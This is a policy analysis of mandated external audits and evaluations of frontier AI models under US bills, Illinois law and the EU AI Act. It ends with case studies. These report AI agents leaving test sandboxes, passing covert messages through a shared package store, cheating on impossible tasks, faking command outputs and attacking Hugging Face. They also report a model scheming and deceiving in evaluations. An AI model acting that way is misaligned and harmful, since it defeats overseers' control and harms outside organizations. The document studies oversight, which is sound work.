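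The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases the reviews a developer needs on both its revenue and its spending. A large developer, which has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, would need an annual audit. A very large developer, which has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period, would also need an IVO's assessment. A company must meet both thresholds, so one that spent $30 billion but had only $4 billion in revenue would not need an IVO's assessment.

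Much of the federal bill's wording on the annual audit matches the Illinois law, including the rules on fees and the contents of the report. But the federal auditor would check only whether the developer complied with its own framework, not whether it met the bill's other requirements, such as publishing a justification for any material change to the framework. The federal government would, however, see more than Illinois will, because a developer that redacted its published audit report would have to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new Commerce Department official.

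The IVO would assess adequacy by judging whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", including for models it uses only internally. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That definition leaves a lot to the IVO's judgment. Suppose a model could speed up drug development but would add a 1-in-10,000 chance of a deadly pandemic. To decide whether that risk is acceptable, the IVO would have to estimate the value of the drugs, the size of the pandemic and its probability, with little experience of estimating any of them. Two honest IVOs could disagree far more easily than two engineers measuring pollution.

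At least every six months, an IVO would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will carry out any recommended fixes, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether the response is adequate. The Under Secretary would receive that opinion within 30 days of the original report. If the IVO concluded that new information made an earlier favorable finding invalid, it would have to report this within a week.

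The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Such assessments would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require any.

### Licensing the verifiers

To get a license, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its test methods, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for prescribing fixes. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to later regulations, which must at least require IVOs to report their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

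The developer would still choose its IVO. The bill doesn't specify who pays, but unless someone other than the developers pays, IVOs would depend on fees from the few companies they assess. If five developers qualified and three IVOs shared the work, losing one client could cost an IVO half its income. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether an organization in that position is independent of the industry. Evidently because of this problem, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the market for IVOs and on threats to their independence.

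The threat of losing a license pushes the other way. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to carry out. An IVO would therefore have a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. But it might also protect itself by recommending dozens of fixes in every report, which would make the important ones harder to notice. Federal agencies protect themselves in a similar way when they try to write litigation-proof environmental statements.

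If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO that had assessed it, but only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade cautious organizations to enter the market, but it would leave almost no one except the Under Secretary able to punish a careless IVO.

### From a referral to an emergency order

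If an IVO determined that a model's safeguards were inadequate in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, but would not have to. The secretary could also act without a referral.

An emergency order would begin as a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary would have to issue a final order based on a written finding. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding.

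The developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court intervened. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

None of the mandated reviews in the earlier cases was connected in quite this way to a power to stop the project. The closest was the FTC's proposal to bar Meta from releasing new products without its privacy assessor's approval. The FRONTIER bill has no such requirement, so a developer could release a model before its IVO had examined it. The IVO could then trigger an emergency order only if it considered the danger imminent.

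### A weakened threshold

An invented example shows how differently the reviewers would treat the same decision. A very large developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into at least 2 of 10 mock company networks without human help. Its newest model breaks into 4. On March 1 the company raises the threshold to 5 and publishes the new framework. It says it made the change because competitors already sell equally capable models. On March 8 it deploys the model without the extra safeguards.

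The Illinois auditor would check that the company had run the test as its framework described, had published a justification and had changed the threshold before deploying. The company did all three, so it complied. In the assessment of internal controls, the auditor might add that executives approved the change the day after seeing the test result, over the safety team's objections. That would be worth knowing, but it would not make the deployment a violation. A federal auditor would check less and reach the same conclusion.

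Small changes to the story would give the auditors something to object to:

| What the developer did | Illinois auditor | FRONTIER auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed the model first and raised the threshold later | Reports a deviation | Reports a deviation | Can object |
| Raised the threshold without ever publishing a reason | Reports a deviation | Can object only if the framework promised a reason | Can object to the company's governance |
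| Published a reason it knew to be false | Can report a violation if the falsehood is material | Has no duty to check | Can object to the company's governance |
| Published an honest reason for a threshold that is too weak | Has no violation to report | Has no violation to report | Can object and recommend a fix |

The last row is the original story, and only the IVO could act on it. The IVO could report that a threshold of 5 is inadequate and recommend restoring the old threshold, or limiting the model to vetted customers until the safeguards are ready. The developer might answer that the model's benefits outweigh its risks because it helps defenders find weaknesses in their own networks. Under the bill's standard, the IVO would have to take that argument seriously.

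The bill has no fine for a company that fails to persuade the IVO and still refuses the recommended fix, though it would fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for denying an IVO access or failing to submit the required response. The Under Secretary's regulations could close this gap because they would have to cover the circumstances that make corrective action mandatory, but the bill doesn't say what those circumstances are. The regulations would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might or might not include a limit on how weak a threshold could be.

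The emergency power would be hard to use here because the model's breaking into four mock networks, though concerning, may not establish that a catastrophe is impending. The model could stay on sale for months while the IVO and the developer exchanged opinions. If someone then used it to attack a hospital network, the IVO could reasonably decide that the danger was imminent, but the harm would already have begun.

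### Other states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but does not require an outside audit. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required one, but the final law does not. In November, New York began registering developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have until January 1 to register, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The Massachusetts House and Senate are still negotiating over an evaluation provision from the Senate.

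California may go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that the state had announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

### The arguments over the bill

Supporters of the FRONTIER bill mostly praise the IVOs. Tests for frontier models go out of date quickly, so writing one into law would be a mistake. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that the bill avoids this by setting a single public standard and letting competing IVOs improve their methods for meeting it. The government could revoke the license of an IVO whose work proved inadequate.

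Competition among IVOs could also work badly, as it did in Gujarat, where auditors competed to please the plants they audited. Whether IVOs would compete on quality depends on how closely the Under Secretary watches them, since a developer that wants a lenient IVO has no reason to complain about it.

Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had been worried about the June draft. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Purser praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" and narrower limits on state laws. Purser still wanted improvements, and Fathom has also asked for a fuller range of government tools. Under the weakened threshold described above, the government would have little to use between a critical report and an emergency order, so more tools might help.

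The main objection is that rules like these would slow innovation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warned against heavy-handed regulation and called for a light-touch law that addresses core concerns. The bill's sponsors tried to accommodate such worries. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and the sponsors wrote in a summary that it would avoid a patchwork of state rules.

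The July bill would stop states from imposing their own substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. This would probably end the Illinois audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws in California, New York and Illinois substantially harmonized, which weakens the argument that developers face a patchwork of state rules. The laws do differ on audits, which only Illinois requires.

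The bill would also give developers some protection from the federal government. Any federal official, including the president, would have to use an emergency order to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

In October 2026, Politico published an alternative bill that Anthropic had drafted and confidentially circulated in Congress. The Next Web reported that under this bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER bill. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

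Safety advocates have also criticized the FRONTIER proposals. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that one group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called the latest version the least prescriptive of three serious bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

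### The bill in December 2026

H.R. 9925 has not become law. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. It adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors, as a category of catastrophic risk. It also sets a federal minimum without overriding stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit requirement could remain in force. Obernolte is still talking with Trahan but has not formally signed on to the new version, according to Hashim and colleagues.

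If the revised bill passed, Illinois might let developers use the federal audit instead of the state's own. SB 315 allows this if a federal law requires audits that are at least substantially equivalent. State officials would have to decide whether the federal audit, a narrower check against a company's own framework, meets that standard.

The two rival bills would give the government more control. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, so a developer could not escape a limit by rewriting its framework. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on IVOs but require government approval before a developer releases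 an advanced model.

Prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Londono points out that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

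Outside audits may start sooner than Illinois requires. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump created in October, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. The Illinois requirement begins a year later.

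## External evaluation under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a government regulator can test a frontier model itself instead of depending on an auditor the developer chose. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, could not enforce them until a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group.

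The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Systemic risk is the risk of widespread harm, for example to public health or security, that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents.

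The Act mostly leaves providers to decide how to meet their duties. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out steps for doing so. Working groups whose chairs included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio drafted the chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers can comply with the Act in other ways. Following the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance but doesn't conclusively prove it.

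### From framework to release

A signatory starts by writing a framework that covers at least four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For each risk, the signatory sets measurable tiers of capability and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before release and give an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

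The provider then tests the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable. Suppose its framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into 5 of 10 mock company networks, and its new model breaks into 4. The Code requires a safety margin, partly because testers may not have found everything the model can do. If the provider sets that margin at one network, it has to treat the model as having reached the tier that requires extra safeguards.

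A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, hold back or restrict the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. This rule links testing to release much more directly than anything in Illinois's audit law. But the signatory sets its own criteria for what counts as acceptable, and must justify them.

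The provider must also review its framework at least once a year after release, assessing both whether it followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate. Assessing adequacy goes beyond Illinois's audit, but the provider makes both assessments itself.

The provider explains its decision in a Model Report, which must include:

- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail
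- the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each
- an account of how the provider decided to proceed, including "whether and how" outside evaluators influenced the decision

As with US privacy assessments, a company can credit the evaluators with a choice it had already made. The random samples are harder to make look better than they are, and the AI Office can ask for more of them.

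The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The provider doesn't have to deliver it until the day of release. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the provider promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Officials may therefore read the justification for a release only after the model is released. The public gets at most a summary, from which the provider can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards if published.

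### The outside evaluators

A signatory must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to its own tests. The Code allows two exceptions.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the Code. The provider must know the older model well and have no reason to think that the older model's risks are unacceptable. The new model can't score materially higher on relevant benchmarks or create materially different ways of causing harm. A company releasing its most capable model yet would usually struggle to meet these conditions, so the exception mostly suits smaller or cheaper models.

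The other exception applies if signatories "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite using early search efforts". The Code's example of such an effort is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days. A provider that finds no qualified evaluator can still release the model, but must account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The German think tank interface had recommended a similar rule, with outside assessment as the default and an exemption only after a failed four-week search.

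Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, secure systems and an agreement to protect confidential information. To count as independent, they must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider and reach their conclusions free from its control. The provider chooses them but must explain the choice in its Model Report. The definition of independence sets no threshold for how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client before the evaluator counts as dependent.

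In July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organizations with a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes the proposal as the office's current view, which may change. A score could make it harder to hire a lenient evaluator, but unlike the Gujarat experiment, the system would not assign evaluators at random.

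After a model's release, the Code also requires the provider to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The provider can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators could expose an error that the provider's chosen evaluator missed, although the provider also sets the criteria for selecting them.

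The provider does not have to accept any evaluator's conclusions. If an outside team gets the model into 7 of the 10 networks, the provider can argue that the team used unrealistic tools and release the model anyway. It would have to include the team's report if one was available and confidentiality allowed, so the AI Office could see the disagreement.

### Who signed

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the original list.

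Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to find its own way to show that it does.

### What the Commission can do itself

The Commission has three main powers over providers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as an escalating sequence.

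The European Commission can start by demanding information. *Article 91* warns providers of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Article 92* lets it demand access to the model, including its source code.

Finally, the Commission can request measures. *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, lists restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it. The Commission can also request safeguards against a systemic risk, but only if its own evaluation, and not just a Model Report, has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

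Although the Act calls these "requests", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than Illinois can impose.

The AI Office's power to test models gives providers a reason to be careful about what they report. In the Facebook case, the Federal Trade Commission received a clean assessment and had no second measurement to compare it with. A provider that tells the AI Office its model could break into only 4 of 10 networks has to consider that officials might run the same test and find that it breaks into 7. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly under an arrangement that included random re-checks, though it also changed how they were paid and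 assigned.

A re-check can show that a model is more capable than the provider claimed, or that users can easily get around a safeguard. It can't settle everything in the report, because deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable still takes judgment, as it would for an IVO.

The Commission also has to test in a way that the provider can't anticipate, because a provider that could record the questions might train the model to pass. A draft of the rules for these evaluations let the Commission require providers to disable logging, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). The final rules, which took effect on August 10, cover access to models, the choice of independent experts and a provider's right to answer preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

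Staffing may be the tighter limit. The evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If providers come to believe the unit will rarely test anything, its power to test will influence their reports less. Hiring outside experts could help, and the AI Office has also used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask for advice on embedded evaluations.

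### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright.

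Over the summer, AI agents at two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. According to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

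This is some of the best evidence that the AI Office reads the documents critically. A regulator supervising only as a ritual would probably have simply filed what the companies sent. But the requests followed two widely reported break-ins, so they don't show how closely the AI Office reads a Model Report when nothing has gone wrong.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of December 6, the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any EU-based organizations.

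### Whether the Act covers testing

Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers doubt that the rules cover these incidents at all.

Their argument starts from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both break-ins happened during testing. If the agents ran on unreleased models, the Act may not have covered those models yet, however much damage the agents did.

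People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code partly supports this view. It calls for signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to use sandboxes (isolated environments) to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out of the company's systems. It also requires them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

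However, a voluntary code can't extend the law it helps companies follow. The Commission's case would be stronger if an agent ran on a model already on the market, because the definition excludes research models only before release. The Commission could also argue that a company that later released the model had to account for the escape in its risk assessment. That would let it examine the test after the fact, but it might still have no power over a model that a company never sells.

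The breadth of the exemption matters for external evaluation because evaluators have the most influence over a release before it happens. If the exemption is broad, the regulator will have the least power over a model when the developer can most easily change it. Environmental assessments had a similar problem when agencies wrote them after choosing a site.

### A reader in Brussels

There is good reason to fear that the Code will mainly produce documents for the AI Office. The provider writes the criteria, applies them to its own model and delivers the full justification around the time of release. It can also start from ready-made text, such as *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The draft is written in the voice of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code. A template like this can help a company avoid overlooking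 a requirement, but it can also help a company produce a respectable framework without changing how it tests or releases its models. The draft is not evidence that any company has done this.

The argument that the Code already shapes release decisions is based mostly on incentives. A signatory has promised to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and the Commission can ask for the evidence. The Code also suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests. A company that follows this suggestion has to plan the release around the testing, so it is more likely to get the results while it can still act on them.

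Maltby argued that companies have little reason to resist social audits that are empty exercises. If the same is true of AI evaluation, Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice is weak evidence that the code requires more than paperwork. But a company might also refuse because paperwork is expensive, and Meta objected to the legal uncertainty as well.

None of this shows that a provider delayed, restricted or improved a model because of the Code. The companies that signed were already testing their models and publishing safety frameworks, so even a release that followed every step of the Code might have happened the same way without it.

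Signatories must keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and give the AI Office the records on request. They must also date each new version of a framework and explain what changed. The AI Office would therefore be better placed than the public to check whether a company set a threshold before or after it saw the test results, and whether an outside evaluator's objection came before a change to the safeguards or the release date.

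## What outside evaluations of frontier models have changed so far

Illinois's audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028, and no public record yet shows that the EU's Code of Practice has changed any decisions. Nearly all the evidence on outside evaluation of frontier models therefore comes from work that developers agreed to voluntarily. For each case, it helps to ask what the developer could still decide, what the evaluator found, what the developer did next, and whether it would have done the same without the evaluation.

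Outside evaluators have clearly led developers to repair safeguards and rewrite reports. Cases in which an evaluator delayed or stopped a release are much harder to find.

### Early cases

Apollo Research, which specializes in detecting deception by AI models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. When testers gave the model a strong goal, it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic released a later version in May and included Apollo's advice in the system card, the technical report it published with the model.

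Anthropic would probably have done much the same without Apollo. Its own staff had found that early versions of the model obeyed harmful instructions too readily, and had worked to correct this. The company attributed much of what Apollo saw to the same flaw. Developers also routinely replace early versions before a release.

The evidence of change is stronger for government evaluations. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and acts for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over a session about half the time and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said in September of that year that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

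The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. AISI and its US counterpart also attacked the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. One of their methods worked on many kinds of request, and Anthropic said it restructured the filters in response rather than fixing a single flaw.

OpenAI would hardly have fixed those two flaws that day if nobody had reported them, though its own staff might have found them later. The effects are real, but they resemble the repairs that follow an audit of financial controls, because the developers made their products safer without reconsidering whether to sell them.

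OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also credited outside tests with informing deployment decisions, though the company has an obvious reason to say so.

### Reviews that improved the paperwork

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the nonprofit METR has reviewed several of them. In a 2025 pilot, METR asked for evidence that Anthropic's draft lacked, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR published its review, which concerned Claude Opus 4, in October, five months after Anthropic released the model.

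The next reviews also came after a release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and, on February 11, issued a report on the model's potential for sabotage. On March 12, METR (2026) published its review of the first and second versions of that report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section in which Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from the same model automating AI research. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to publish a revised version.

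A better argument is worth having, and a poorly supported conclusion can still be correct, but Anthropic's customers had been using the model for three months by then. These risk reports improved, but no public evidence shows that a decision changed. Friesema and Culhane saw the reverse in environmental reviews, where projects changed more often than statements improved.

In other work, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A company can answer criticism of its reasoning by rewriting a paragraph, but fixing vulnerabilities like these requires changing the system.

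Companies also change course without outside help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff saw new kinds of failure during limited use of a model trained for long tasks. The company's tests had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. This is a clearer change of decision than any in METR's reviews. It is also a reason for caution in crediting outside evaluators, because a developer that pauses a model after their report might have paused it anyway.

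### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Within days, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

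On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked command outputs, though all the faking the investigators saw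 was small-scale.

The investigators' conclusions depended heavily on which records they received. They had planned to stay for two days, and OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They tested whether this set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. Until the last visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the cheating.

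The records were good, but there were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for three people to read. They had AI agents do most of the reading, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's.

OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its plans to prevent another attack were adequate. The inquiry also did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or their attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators couldn't test the main model involved because OpenAI had already deactivated it. Their task was to establish what had happened, and they had no mandate to assess the decisions OpenAI still had to make.

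The inquiry changed the public account of the attack. People had previously thought that only one or two agents took part, but about 700 did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI acknowledges that the inquiry informed its own analysis, but this acknowledgment is too general to show that the company changed a particular safeguard as a result.

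METR used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis but took no payment, so it did not depend on a fee the way Gujarat's auditors had. It still depends on companies for access. In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They said this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

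### Evaluators inside the companies

A review after an incident comes too late to prevent it, and a test shortly before release may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before selling it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a tester who sees only the model can't check these procedures.

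The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, partly agrees about timing. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says reviews of a test's design are most valuable early, when the developer can still refine it. But the forum describes its members as choosing when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like" access. The law did not require either promise, but both companies were under pressure after the summer's break-ins and had made commitments on outside evaluation under a White House accord.

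Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

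OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Two of the assessors published their own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
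|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
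| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Independent, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers placed inside the company | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

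OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's principles for assessors include time for it to fix what they find. A delay makes more sense for a security hole that criminals could use than for a finding that a model behaves badly, since customers might want to know about the behavior before the company has fixed it.

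Critics thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

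OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce does not describe its access as employee-like. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

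Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, because OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience. This work may well do more for safety than a public report, since the people who train the model can use it immediately. But outsiders will find it harder to tell what Goodfire recommended and what OpenAI ignored. Transluce's full findings will at least go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the research staff will see the parts the public can't.

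Redactions can matter a lot even when the company has no veto. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of Facebook's blacked-out privacy assessments had much less information.

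According to NPR, the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to AI systems that build their own successors, and some people in the field called for new regulation. Whether it changed anything inside Anthropic is not yet public.

### Models that recognize a test

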